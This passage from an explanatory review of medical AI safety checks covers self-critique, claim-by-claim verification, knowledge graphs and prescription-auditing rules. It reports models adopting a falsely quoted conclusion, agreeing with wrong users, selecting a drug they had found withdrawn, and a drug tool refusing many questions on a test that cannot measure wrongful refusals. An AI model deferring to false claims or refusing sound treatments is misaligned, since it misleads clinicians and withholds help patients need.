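Most of the gain came before any criticism. In a separate comparison on MedQA, step-by-step prompting scored 55.0%. Adding the specialists' analyses raised the score to 62.0%, adding the summary raised it to 65.0%, and adding the votes and revisions raised it to 67.0%. The panel also made little difference on PubMedQA, the only question set that supplies a research abstract with each question. GPT-3.5's score fell from 73.7% to 72.9%, and GPT-4's rose from 76.2% to 76.8%. Writing from several points of view may help a model recall more medical knowledge, but these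 scores give little reason to think it makes the model better at judging a text.

### When both passes make the same mistake

A second reviewer is most useful when they make different mistakes from the first. When a model criticises its own answer, it usually has the same retrieved text and the same knowledge from training as when it wrote the answer. It also sees the draft, which may influence its verdict.

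A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each pass is wrong with probability $p$, and that when both are wrong they make the same mistake. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two passes always fail together. If the draft is wrong, the second pass misses the error with probability

$$p+\rho(1-p)$$

If 200 of 1,000 draft prescriptions are wrong, the error rate is $p=0.2$. With errors independent of those in the first pass, the second pass misses 20% of the wrong drafts and catches 160. With a correlation of 0.7 between the two passes' errors, it misses 76% and catches 48.

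The second pass would also flag 48 of the 800 correct drafts. Because the two passes are equally accurate, the number of errors it catches always equals the number of correct drafts it flags, whatever the correlation. Replacing every flagged draft with the second answer would therefore leave 200 wrong prescriptions, as before. To reduce that number, the second pass must be more accurate than the first, which is possible because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Otherwise the disagreements are useful only if a pharmacist or an outside database settles them.

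Adding more passes with the same inputs does not solve the problem. If all seven specialists in a panel receive the misprinted entry, a unanimous vote may mean only that the model followed that entry seven times.

### What happens when a model receives its own conclusion

Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026), in *From Mutation to Medication*, measured how strongly an earlier conclusion influences a later recommendation. They used 312 cases from CIViC, a public database of cancer mutations. In each case, the database links the patient's mutation to resistance against the proposed drug. Seven commercial models received the cancer type, the mutation and the drug, and gave one of four verdicts. The researchers counted "strongly recommend" and "consider" as endorsing the drug.

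When asked in a separate call whether the mutation was associated with resistance, the models answered yes in 63.5% to 88.5% of cases. Some still endorsed many of the same drugs. GPT-4o mini endorsed 78.3% of the drugs for which it had itself reported resistance.

The researchers then quoted each model's answer back to it and asked again for a recommendation. In the cases where the model had stated the resistance, endorsement fell to between 0.0% and 3.5%. This looks like a success for self-critique, so they repeated the test on those cases with a false quotation, telling each model that it had reached the opposite conclusion. The table gives the share of drugs endorsed by four of the seven models:

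| Model | No conclusion quoted | False conclusion quoted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.9% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 9.1% | 16.7% |

After the false quotation, the seven models endorsed between 16.7% and 95.2% of the drugs. The lowest rate was o4-mini's, but it had already endorsed 9.1% before the quotation, so the false conclusion changed fewer than 16.7% of its answers. For Claude Opus 5, the rise was small enough to be due to chance. The effect on GPT-4.1 was much more serious, as its rate of strong recommendations rose from 6.3% to 55.6%.

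The prompt also included an instruction, similar to a self-critique prompt, to base the judgment on the evidence for the specific mutation. Given alone, this instruction changed endorsement by an average of only 0.9 points, while a quoted conclusion without the instruction lowered it by 35.3. The models mostly followed the quoted conclusion, whether it was true or false.

Ashrafi and Daneshjou did not test the models with the same conclusion attributed to someone else, so the models may defer to any stated conclusion and not especially to their own. The models whose answers shifted most had also endorsed drugs most readily from the start, and seven models are too few to separate the two tendencies. CIViC's classifications are also open to dispute. A second database, OncoKB, contained assessments of 175 of the cases and confirmed the resistance in only 41. The endorsement rates are therefore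 uncertain measures of error, but this matters less for the effect of the quotation, because the researchers compared the same cases with and without it.

By contrast, in the experiments by Jeripity Venkata and by Mo and colleagues, reminding a model of its own answer had little effect when the same message contained false text. An earlier conclusion may therefore influence a model strongly when nothing in the prompt contradicts it, but much less when a retrieved text does. If so, self-critique is especially likely to fail when the model has copied an error from the retrieved text, because its draft and the text both support the wrong answer.

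### Where another look can help

The best evidence for self-critique is indirect. It comes from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that this reduced hallucinations, which they define broadly as misleading medical content, in 86.4% of comparisons. Of the errors that remained, 64% to 72% came from faulty reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. A model could in principle correct such errors without new information.

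The 86.4% is a share of comparisons, so it does not show how many errors the technique removed. Reasoning before an answer also differs from criticising one, because the model has no draft to influence it. Reasoning first does not always help, either. When Tang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to think step by step, its average score on the nine question sets fell from 67.8% to 58.3%, while GPT-4's barely changed. Those models are old, but more reasoning also made the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro more vulnerable to false statements in MedMisBench. In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues tested medical reasoning models for faithful reasoning and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They found a trade-off between safety and performance in every model.

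A warning can also reduce hallucinations without giving the model new evidence. In a Mount Sinai study described in eMarketer's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*, six chatbots received medical scenarios that each contained an invented detail, such as a test that does not exist. Warning them that some of the information might be inaccurate lowered the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. The models could evidently reject some invented details that they accepted without the warning, but 44% is still far too high for unsupervised use.

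Self-critique is therefore most likely to help when the facts needed to find the error are in the prompt or are common medical knowledge. If the draft for the woman with knee pain recommends ibuprofen, self-critique may catch the error, because the request mentions her kidney disease and past ulcer, and the danger of ibuprofen for such patients is well known. It is much less likely to correct the dose of 8 grams, because the model must recall the right maximum and use it instead of the printed one.

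Developers can make the second pass more independent by having it answer before it receives the draft, withholding the retrieved text, or using a different model. Each change should make the two passes' errors less correlated, although models trained on similar data may still share some mistakes. None of them helps much with a drug approved after the models were trained, because the second pass has no knowledge of its own to compare with the text.

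## Checking an answer claim by claim against its sources

A claim-level check compares each statement in the answer with a written source, such as a guideline or the patient's chart, whereas in self-critique the model looks for mistakes using only what it already has. Checking each claim can expose a dangerous sentence that a single score for an otherwise good answer might hide.

### Claims, evidence and labels

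A language model first splits the answer into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. A search program then looks for evidence on each claim, either in the passages used to write the answer or elsewhere. A checker labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and the system keeps the supported claims and rewrites, withholds or flags the rest.

The labels come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if accepting the first means having to accept the second, and contradicts it if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise the label is neutral, which here means unsupported. An NLI model learns from labelled pairs of texts and gives each of the three labels a probability. A general language model can do the same task when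 prompted. In either case, the task assumes the premise is true and does not include checking it.

In this invented example, a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a bladder infection. The system retrieves a guideline that recommends the antibiotic co-trimoxazole twice a day, but a misprint gives the course as 30 days instead of 3. The guideline does not mention warfarin. The model answers, "Prescribe co-trimoxazole, which treats bladder infections. She should take it once a day for 30 days. It is safe with her warfarin."

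| Claim | Guideline text | Label | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trimoxazole treats bladder infections | Recommends it for them | Supported | Keep |
| She should take it once a day | Twice a day | Contradicted | Change to twice a day |
| The course lasts 30 days | 30 days (misprint) | Supported | Keep |
| Co-trimoxazole is safe with warfarin | No mention of warfarin | Unsupported | Withhold, or search again |

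The revised answer has the right frequency, but the course is still ten times too long. The claim about warfarin is false because co-trimoxazole can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause serious bleeding. Withholding the claim removes the false reassurance but leaves the antibiotic in the answer without a warning. If the model had not mentioned warfarin, the check would have had no claim about it to examine.

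Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors, and any claim the splitter drops is never checked. "It is safe with her warfarin" makes sense alone only if the splitter replaces "it" with the drug's name. For this reason, *Baichuan-M3*, a medical model whose developers check claims during training, uses a splitter that resolves pronouns. Conditions are also easy to lose. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instructs its splitter to keep any negation, uncertainty or condition inside the claim, so that "reduces X when taken with food" does not become "reduces X". *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) found that models varied widely at splitting clinical notes. Gemini produced relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent ones.

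### Correcting answers about cancer treatment

In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) tested the whole procedure, including the revision. GPT-4o answered each question from seven guideline passages, then split its answer into facts, typically about seven. For each fact, the system searched the guidelines again, and GPT-4o judged the fact true or false from the seven closest passages. It rewrote the false facts, rechecked them up to three times, and put the corrections into the answer. The question also counted as evidence, so the check did not reject a patient's details just because no guideline mentioned them.

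Medical experts assessed the verdicts and the final answers for 215 questions:

| Question set | Questions | Wrong facts caught | Flags that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (used to tune the prompts) | 50 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real tumour board cases | 40 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
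| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

Outside the tuning set, the check missed about half of the wrong facts but raised few false alarms. After a false alarm, the model usually rewrote the fact without making it wrong, but on the tumour board cases 17% of these unnecessary rewrites introduced an error.

The tumour board cases came from meetings where specialists discuss real patients, and no guideline passage answers such questions directly. Half of these answers improved, which is the best evidence that the check can help in practice. This evidence comes from 40 cases assessed by one supervised rater, whereas four physicians independently rated the 60-question set.

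The highest hallucination detection rate that Vladika and colleagues report is 80%, achieved by MedGemma 27B on the tuning questions. GPT-4o detected 50% of hallucinations on those questions, 38% on the 60-question set and 25% on the tumour board cases. Only 1% or 2% of the facts in these sets were hallucinations, so each rate is based on a few errors.

In one comparison, the check caught 44% of the wrong facts when the prompts had no worked examples, and 95% of its flags were correct. Adding four examples raised the share of wrong facts caught to 78% but lowered the share of correct flags to 61%. The researchers preferred the higher detection rate because the rewriting step could dismiss a false alarm, but no later step would catch a missed error.

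Checking and rewriting used about ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as writing the first answer. For a strong model, this may improve answers little more than self-critique does. On AMEGA, a benchmark of adherence to guidelines, the check raised GPT-4o's score by 1.1 points, while Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, raised it by 2.9. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 1.6 points from the check and 1.5 from Self-Refine. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with less knowledge of its own, gained 4.4 points from the check and 0.8 from Self-Refine.

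Some of the work comes from checking the same claim repeatedly. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes storing past verdicts and reusing them when a new claim has the same meaning, which cut external searches by about 85% during training. The developers were checking many answers to the same question, so a hospital with more varied questions would probably see a smaller reduction.

Self-critique also doesn't give the doctor a source for each fact. In a randomised trial with 356 clinicians, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a treatment recommendation into claims linked to guidelines greatly increased trust in it compared with traditional explanations. More trust is useful only if the labels are accurate. A doctor who sees claims marked as verified may look less carefully for errors the check missed.

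### Checking text against the patient's record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks text about a patient against the patient's own notes, since a guideline cannot confirm what happened to a particular patient. Llama 3.1 70B splits both the text and the notes into short statements. For each statement in the text, a search finds up to 50 statements from the notes, and the same model labels the statement "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". In one case, an AI-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube. VeriFact labelled the claim "Not Supported" because the notes recorded that staff had inserted the tube for a procedure.

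The test used 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Each patient had one summary written by a doctor and one by a model. Three clinicians labelled every statement, which took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label, whereas VeriFact's models ran on a single machine with four graphics processors. The labelled statements are public as PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), so other groups can test their checkers on them.

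On the AI-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on 88.8% of atomic claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact performs as well as individual clinicians, but the comparison favours the software. A majority verdict removes some of the random errors in individual labels, so it is easier to match than another clinician's label.

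High agreement can also hide missed errors, because most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported. The clinicians themselves were much less consistent on the atomic claims in these summaries that at least one of them had marked "Not Supported", with pairs agreeing only 34% of the time. Their judgments are therefore least certain as a standard for the statements that a safety check most needs to catch.

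VeriFact did worse on the doctors' summaries. Even with "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed" merged into one label, it agreed with the clinicians on only about 79% of statements. The doctors had drawn on conversations and on notes from other departments that were missing from the dataset, so a true statement could have no support in the available record. VeriFact also tended to assign "Not Supported" where clinicians chose "Not Addressed", which could make new information look like an error.

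Splitting the text into atomic claims made the doctors' summaries easier to check. Almost 20% of the original sentences were fragments, instructions or other text that could not be true or false, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims. But the splitting also produced some nonsensical claims. One summary listed several tests that together had found no heart or lung problem and no infection around the eye. From this, the model extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no eye infection.

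VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, so an outdated medication list would support the claim that the patient still takes a drug the doctor has stopped. Adding dates and putting the notes in chronological order did not improve agreement, which suggests the model made little use of this information. VeriFact also cannot detect omissions, such as an allergy the summary should have included.

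### Support scores that miss unsupported claims

Some systems reduce the labels to one score for the whole text, which takes little compute but can miss important errors. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had three models write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials. A small NLI model estimated how strongly the trial's record supported each sentence of a summary, and the summary's score was the average. One annotator then graded 51 of the summaries by hand on six criteria.

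Unsupported claims were the worst problem, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The NLI score had almost no correlation with these grades (−0.058), although its correlation with the combined grade was 0.30. With a sample of 51, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be between roughly −0.3 and 0.2, so a weak relationship is possible but a strong one is unlikely.

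Williams suggests that a plausible addition, such as a sentence about how a drug works, can receive a normal score because the record does not contradict it. Such a sentence should be classified as neutral, not entailed, so if Williams is right, the NLI model was classifying these sentences incorrectly. Averaging may have hidden the problem further, since one invented sentence among ten barely changes the mean. The average scores were also very low, from 0.16 to 0.25 depending on the model, so many faithful sentences may also have scored low. The result is a good reason not to approve summaries based on this score, but a stronger checker that reports each claim separately might do better.

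Another weakness of many NLI checks is that they compare one pair of sentences at a time. A guideline may recommend a drug in one sentence and exclude patients with kidney disease two sentences later. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to read the whole answer and all the sources together. Its F1 for contradictions was 89.2, compared with 70.0 for a version that read isolated pairs. Nearly all the contradictions in the dataset were written for it (3,246, against 94 that occurred naturally), and natural ones may be harder to detect.

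How many contradictions readers find also depends on what the checker shows them. In a study with 30 people, those given links to whole documents found 27.9% of the contradictions. Showing only the supporting sentences did not help (23.4%), but showing both supporting and contradicting sentences raised the rate to 51.9%. Readers who see only a supporting citation can assume that no other source disagrees.

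### Auditing with the model's own attention

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, propose a cheaper method, ClinTrace, that needs no second model. As a language model generates each piece of a summary, its attention heads assign weights to the earlier text. ClinTrace averages these weights over all heads and layers, adds them up within each source sentence, and keeps the largest total:

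$$g_t=\max_j\sum_{i\in S_j}\bar a_t(i)$$

Here $\bar a_t(i)$ is the average weight that output piece $t$ gives to source piece $i$, and $S_j$ is a source sentence. Combining $g_t$ over a generated sentence gives its groundedness score. A low score means that the model's attention was spread thinly over the source, which can be a sign that the model invented the content. In one example, the lowest-scoring sentence said that a doctor had emphasised the need for further investigation, when the doctor had not emphasised this.

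Yan and colleagues tested the method on summaries of medical conversations and radiology reports. They measured how often a supported sentence scored higher than an unsupported one, where chance is 0.5. The result was 0.77 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, and 0.59 for Qwen3-8B, a general model. They attribute the difference to medical training, but the two models differ in other ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

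Withholding the 20% of HuatuoGPT's output with the lowest scores raised the share of supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. Per 100 sentences, this removes about 16 of the 38 unsupported ones and 4 supported ones, so more than a quarter of the remaining sentences are still unsupported. The method needs almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the model's attention weights. A misprint copied from a source would probably score well, because copying concentrates attention on one source sentence.

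### When the check reads the passage that misled the model

Ordinary claim checks have the same weakness, because they measure whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved text, not whether that text is true. If the answer copies an error from the text, a more accurate NLI model would only be more likely to label the error as supported.

The prompt that Ji and colleagues use for labelling claims restricts the checker to the retrieved passages. The checker labels a claim "Entail" if even one passage explicitly supports it. These rules are sensible for measuring faithfulness, but they allow a wrong dose to be labelled "Entail" because of a misprint in one passage.

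Searching again for each claim gives some protection. Vladika and colleagues found that this caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms than checking claims against the original passages. But the second search covered the same collection, and a copied claim closely resembles the sentence it came from, so a search for "The course lasts 30 days" is likely to return the misprinted guideline again.

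A source is independent of the retrieved passages if its errors have a different origin from theirs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers repeat a wrong figure from their passages. Rereading the same passages catches none of these errors. An independent reference that is wrong 2% of the time would catch about 49 and raise about 19 false alarms among the 950 correct answers. If 30 of the 50 errors had also spread to that reference, it would catch at most 20. When the passages and the reference disagree, a pharmacist or a rule about which source takes priority has to settle the disagreement.

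The order of the steps can also create some independence. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), the model drafts its answer without retrieval, and the system then searches the guidelines for evidence for each claim. Because the draft comes before retrieval, the model cannot copy a misprint from the retrieved text, and a correct draft would conflict with the misprinted guideline. This helps only if the system reports the conflict. If it always changes the draft to match the guideline, it will add the misprint to a correct answer.

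*PanCanBench* (2026), a test of answers about pancreatic cancer, checks claims against evidence from outside the answer's own sources. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each check every claim using web search, and a claim counts as wrong only if both reject it. This reduces false alarms but misses more errors. If each model caught 80% of errors and their misses were independent, both would catch the same error only 64% of the time. In a hospital, it may be safer to flag a claim when either model rejects it.

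### What a knowledge graph can add

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "co-trimoxazole, interacts with, warfarin". A guideline on bladder infections may not mention warfarin, but a graph that contains this triple will return it whenever the system looks up the two drugs, so it can catch a contraindication that the passage omits. The graph would not correct the 30-day course unless it also stored treatment lengths.

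MedRAGChecker combines NLI with the Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph, a large public collection of links between drugs, genes and diseases. It matches a claim's subject, relation and object to the graph by comparing their wording. A method called TransE then estimates whether the triple is plausible. TransE represents the subject, relation and object as vectors $h$, $r$ and $t$, trained so that $h+r$ lies close to $t$ for facts in the graph. A shorter distance gives a higher score. The system blends this score with the quality of the match in wording to get $s_{\text{KG}}$, and then adds the NLI model's probability of entailment, $p_{\text{NLI}}$:

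$$P^*=\sigma\bigl(\beta\,\text{logit}(p_{\text{NLI}})+(1-\beta)\,\text{logit}(s_{\text{KG}})\bigr)$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the text score counts. With $\beta=0.5$, a claim that scores 0.93 on the text and 0.05 on the graph gets a combined score of 0.46. If the graph has no match for the claim, the system uses the text score alone.

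Ji and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that doctors recommend aspirin for fever in children with viral infections. The retrieved passage said that aspirin reduces fever, but also gave a partial warning about Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness that aspirin can trigger in such children. The text check missed the warning and scored the claim 0.93. The graph linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, and the syndrome to children and viral infections, which lowered the combined score to 0.20. The graph would have provided the same links even if the passage had contained no warning.

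The example is more useful as an explanation than as evidence. It gives the graph score as −0.70, although the formula allows only values between 0 and 1. Detecting the danger also requires joining several links, and the researchers acknowledge that their matching can fail on such claims.

They tested the system on answers to about 2,900 questions from four biomedical datasets. GPT-4.1 labelled the claims, and the researchers trained smaller medical models to reproduce its labels, which avoids paying for GPT-4.1 every time the check runs. Together, the smaller models matched 87.4% of its labels. Their F1 was 95.0 for neutral claims but only 41.3 for contradictions, the label that matters most for safety. GPT-4.1's labels are an uncertain standard, since GPT-4o's labels matched 96.2% of them for research questions but only 32.1% for patients' questions from Reddit.

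To find out whether the graph improved the verdicts, annotators reviewed safety-related claims whose verdicts it had changed. They agreed with the text check alone 63.4% of the time and with the combined check 69.8% of the time. These rates add up to more than 100%, which would be impossible if the two checks had given opposite verdicts on every claim, so the scoring must have been looser than that. Because the annotators judged the claims using the retrieved passages, the comparison cannot show how often the graph catches a danger that the passages omit, which is the main reason to add a graph.

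Adding the graph lowered the measured rate of safety errors in answers by the model Med-Qwen2-7B from 19.6% to 12.6%. The answers had not changed, so the rate fell only because the smaller models labelled fewer claims as contradicted.

Coverage is another limit. The system could match between 4% and 88% of claims to a pair of terms in the graph, depending on the dataset and the model that wrote the answers. A missing link between two drugs does not show that they are safe together, because the graph may not contain the interaction.

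A general graph also lacks the patient's own medication list. *Dossier fact checking in electronic health records while preserving patient privacy* turns a claim into a database query over both the patient's record and a graph of general medical facts. The language model that writes the query receives the medical terms and the layout of the database, but not the record itself. For the woman with the bladder infection, the record would show that she takes warfarin, and the graph could supply its interaction with co-trimoxazole. If the answer recommends the antibiotic without mentioning her other drugs, the system can find the interaction only by treating the recommendation as a claim that the antibiotic suits her and checking that claim against everything she takes.

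## Checking prescriptions with rules, drug databases and people

A prescription contains little more than a drug, a dose and a schedule, so software can check it against the patient's record without reading the text that led a model to recommend it. If a guideline misprints a dose, the model can recommend the wrong dose, and a claim-by-claim check against the same guideline can miss the error. The misprint doesn't affect a dose limit that a pharmacist entered in a separate database.

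### What a rule compares

Take the invented woman with a bladder infection who already takes warfarin, and suppose her chart also lists an allergy to sulfonamides, a family of antibiotics. The model copies the guideline's misprint and prescribes co-trimoxazole twice a day for 30 days. Five common rules would treat this prescription as follows:

| Rule | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dose and duration | 30 days with the usual 3 | Alert |
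| Interaction | Co-trimoxazole and warfarin with a table of harmful pairs | Alert |
| Allergy | The drug's ingredients with her listed allergies | Alert |
| Indication | Her diagnosis with the drug's approved uses | Pass |
| Withdrawn drugs | The drug with a regulator's list | Pass |

A dose rule is an inequality. If $d$ is the size of one dose and $n$ the number of doses a day, the software raises an alert when

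$$d\times n> D_{\max}(\text{drug},\text{age},\text{kidney function})$$

Paracetamol at 2 grams four times a day is 8 grams a day, above the limit of 4. The allergy rule needs more steps because "sulfonamide" does not appear in "co-trimoxazole". The software has to look up the drug's ingredients, find sulfamethoxazole, and then look up its drug family.

Rules that check for drug interactions and allergies will miss any that are not in the drug database or the patient's record. They also check only prescribed drugs, so they will not flag a needed drug that was left out.

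Some systems, such as PACE-RAG, don't check for drug interactions. The University of Wisconsin–Madison School of Pharmacy reported that OpenEvidence returned a dangerously high dose, and a dose limit is the obvious protection against such errors.

### Combining rules with a language model

Rules need exact inputs, but prescriptions and patient notes are often untidy. *Rx Strategist* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) described an early system that used a language model to supply those inputs. Software reads an image of the prescription, and GPT-4o-mini sorts the text into diagnoses, drugs and doses. The system then looks up each active ingredient in a database of 1,780 and converts the diseases that ingredient treats into ICD-10 codes, the international codes for diagnoses. It compares these with the patient's codes to decide whether the drug is appropriate.

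Read literally, the published rule approves a drug only if the patient has every condition the drug treats. That would reject losartan for a patient with high blood pressure but no diabetic kidney disease, so the rule the system uses is presumably less strict. For each drug that passes, the system follows links in a knowledge graph from the drug to the disease to the recommended dose for the patient's age. It flags any dose that differs from the standard starting dose, because the prescriptions lacked the detailed history that might justify a different one. The system then combines the results and explains the verdict.

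Phan and colleagues tested Rx Strategist on 20 prescriptions from Vietnamese hospitals, using the verdicts of three experienced pharmacists as the standard. Its accuracy was 75.9%, the same as that of a pharmacist with five years' experience, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 70.4%. These percentages are consistent with 108 ingredients, 33 of them inappropriate. If those counts are right, Rx Strategist caught 20 of the 33, the pharmacist 18 and GPT-4o-mini 8. Approving every ingredient would have scored 69.4%, so overall accuracy shows little of the difference between Rx Strategist and GPT-4o-mini alone.

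When an ingredient was missing from the database, Rx Strategist let the language model generate the diagnosis codes, which reintroduces the kind of error that a database should prevent. The researchers had interaction data for only 27 ingredients and tested these data in a separate experiment.

*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. Its system, PharmGraph-Auditor, stores numerical limits in ordinary database tables and interactions, ingredients and drug families in a graph. A language model first divides the audit into small tasks, such as checking one drug's dose. A fixed program then writes the database query for each task, so the model cannot invent a field or query the wrong source. Dose queries go to the tables, and allergy queries follow the graph from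 a drug to its ingredients and their families.

A single dose query can return dozens of rules for different kinds of patient. The system first looks for one that fits the patient exactly, such as a rule for a 65-year-old with a particular level of kidney function. If it finds none, it tries a more general rule, such as one for any kidney impairment, and finally the standard adult dose. Using the standard dose could be unsafe if the database is missing the rule for kidney disease, because a dose too high for the patient would then look normal.

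The language model receives only the selected rule and writes a report that links each finding to its source text. If the rule depends on a test result missing from the patient's record, the model should report the gap instead of giving a verdict. In one worked case, a 59-year-old woman takes abemaciclib for breast cancer and rifampin for tuberculosis. Her abemaciclib dose is normal, but rifampin strongly activates an enzyme that breaks down abemaciclib, so the system can find the problem only by considering the two drugs together.

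### How the hybrid system compared with older rules

Zhu and colleagues tested PharmGraph-Auditor on the records of 100 hospital inpatients. They checked each for five kinds of problem, which gave 500 checks and 37 genuine errors. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Reviewer | Errors found (of 37) | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior pharmacist, from memory | 17 | 0 | 100% | 45.9% |
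| Hospital's existing rule system | 25 | 23 | 52.1% | 67.6% |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 | 9 | 74.3% | 70.3% |

PharmGraph-Auditor found only one more error than the old rules, which staff had maintained for over 20 years, but it raised fewer than half as many false alarms. It also found different errors, including most of the problems that involved special populations, such as patients with poor kidney function. The old rules missed all of these problems because the relevant facts were in free-text notes that the rules could not use.

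The new system did worst on indications, where only 46% of its alerts were correct. For example, it flagged saline because package inserts do not list flushing a drip line as a medical use. Nurses do this routinely, so a hospital would have to add such practices to the database or keep getting false alerts.

The answer key favours PharmGraph-Auditor because the same pharmacist who had first reviewed the prescriptions from memory produced the key by reviewing them again using the system's own database. The key was therefore less likely to include errors that the database did not cover. The pharmacist's perfect precision means only that they did not later change their mind about any error they had reported.

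In a further experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than 1,000 artificial prescriptions, each with an error that contradicted a package insert. PharmGraph-Auditor found 95.0% of the errors with a precision of 79.2%. When the model instead read each drug's whole insert in one pass, recall fell to 76.5% and precision to 57.6%. Without any text, the figures were 52.3% and 39.3%. Selecting the relevant rule and dividing the work into small tasks therefore added about as much improvement as providing the insert had. The artificial errors were probably easier to find than real ones, because each came from a sentence in an insert.

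### When the database is wrong or incomplete

A drug database can contain mistakes, especially if a language model filled it. Zhu and colleagues used language models to extract facts from package inserts and other drug documents, then compared the results for 100 documents with a pharmacist's work. Depending on the model, 12% to 18% of the extracted records were wrong, and the models missed 14% to 15% of the records they should have found. Each record keeps the sentence it came from, so a pharmacist can correct it, but someone has to do this before the database is used to check prescriptions, because a wrong limit could let a wrong dose pass.

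Missing database entries cause a different problem. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests a system that checks recommendations for cancer drugs. The researchers removed five molecular profiles, which describe a tumour's genetic changes, from the system's database. On the 165 affected cases, the system still detected every safety violation they had defined, but its accuracy was only 47.9% because it no longer accepted many recommendations it had previously supported. Doubting a drug when evidence is missing is safer than approving it, but a doctor who receives many warnings about good treatments may stop reading them.

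DrugClaw, which Wang and colleagues built alongside their DrugAudit benchmark, answers questions about drugs and can refuse when its databases lack the evidence. It does not audit prescriptions. It first converts drug names to a common form, so that "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" lead to the same entries. It then chooses which of 57 drug resources to search, retrieves matching records from sources such as labels approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and attaches those records to its answer. If the evidence is still insufficient after two rounds, it searches the web.

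DrugClaw's answers scored 0.685 out of 1 on DrugAudit, compared with 0.461 for the best rival system and 0.401 for GPT-5 without tools. DrugClaw also scored 0.918 on a measure that gives full marks for citing original regulatory or research records and fewer for citing summaries of them. The next best system scored 0.817.

DrugClaw refused 41% to 48% of the questions, depending on its settings. Many of these refusals were correct, because the reference answer also reported no data. A judging model agreed with 91% to 97% of the refusals on which it gave a readable verdict. But 30% to 50% of the verdicts on DrugClaw's answers were unreadable, and the researchers left these out of the answer score. They had also written the questions from records in the kinds of database that DrugClaw searches. The test therefore shows that DrugClaw is good at finding records it has access to, but shows much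 less about how it would handle a new drug whose records have not yet reached those databases.

### Drugs that regulators have withdrawn

A list of withdrawn drugs is simple to check, and language models need one because their training data can include years of favourable articles about a drug no longer on sale. *Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) presents 103 multiple-choice questions in which the most plausible answer is a drug that regulators have withdrawn, banned or given a prominent safety warning. One such drug is rofecoxib, a painkiller taken off the market in 2004 because of its risks to the heart.

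Their system uses one language model in five roles. The first separates medical questions from ordinary conversation, and the second handles the conversation. For a medical question, the model recommends a drug, extracts the names of the drug and the disease, and then, as a safety auditor, searches the web for a withdrawal or ban. If the auditor rejects the drug, the model tries again with that drug excluded, up to three times. If it still finds no safe option, it should refuse to answer.

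Osama and colleagues report that this cut unsafe recommendations by about 53%. For five open models, the error rate fell from 90–99% to 36–41%, so more than a third of the answers still counted as unsafe after the audit. The drops ranged from 53 to 63 percentage points, so the reported figure matches the smallest improvement.

The error rate seems to include definite answers other than the drug in question. Without the audit, for instance, GPT-OSS-120B had an error rate of 94.2% but chose that drug 76.7% of the time. Across the five models, the drug was chosen between 77% and 97% of the time without the audit and between 26% and 34% with it.

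None of the questions had a safe drug as its expected answer, so a system that refused every question would have had a perfect safety score. The test therefore cannot measure how often the auditor rejects a good treatment. This matters especially because doctors can still prescribe some drugs that carry a prominent warning, and refusing such a drug would be a mistake for some patients.

Osama and colleagues call the check deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same verdict. But the auditor is a language model that reads search results, and it can misread them or rely too heavily on a bad page. Checking drugs directly against a maintained list would be much closer to deterministic. In one of their examples, GPT-5.3 found that rofecoxib was no longer on the market and still selected it, perhaps because the textbook answer is usually expected in an exam question. Here the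 model relied too little on the retrieved text, and a fixed rule would have blocked the drug however the model interpreted the search result.

### Doximity's test of its own dose checker

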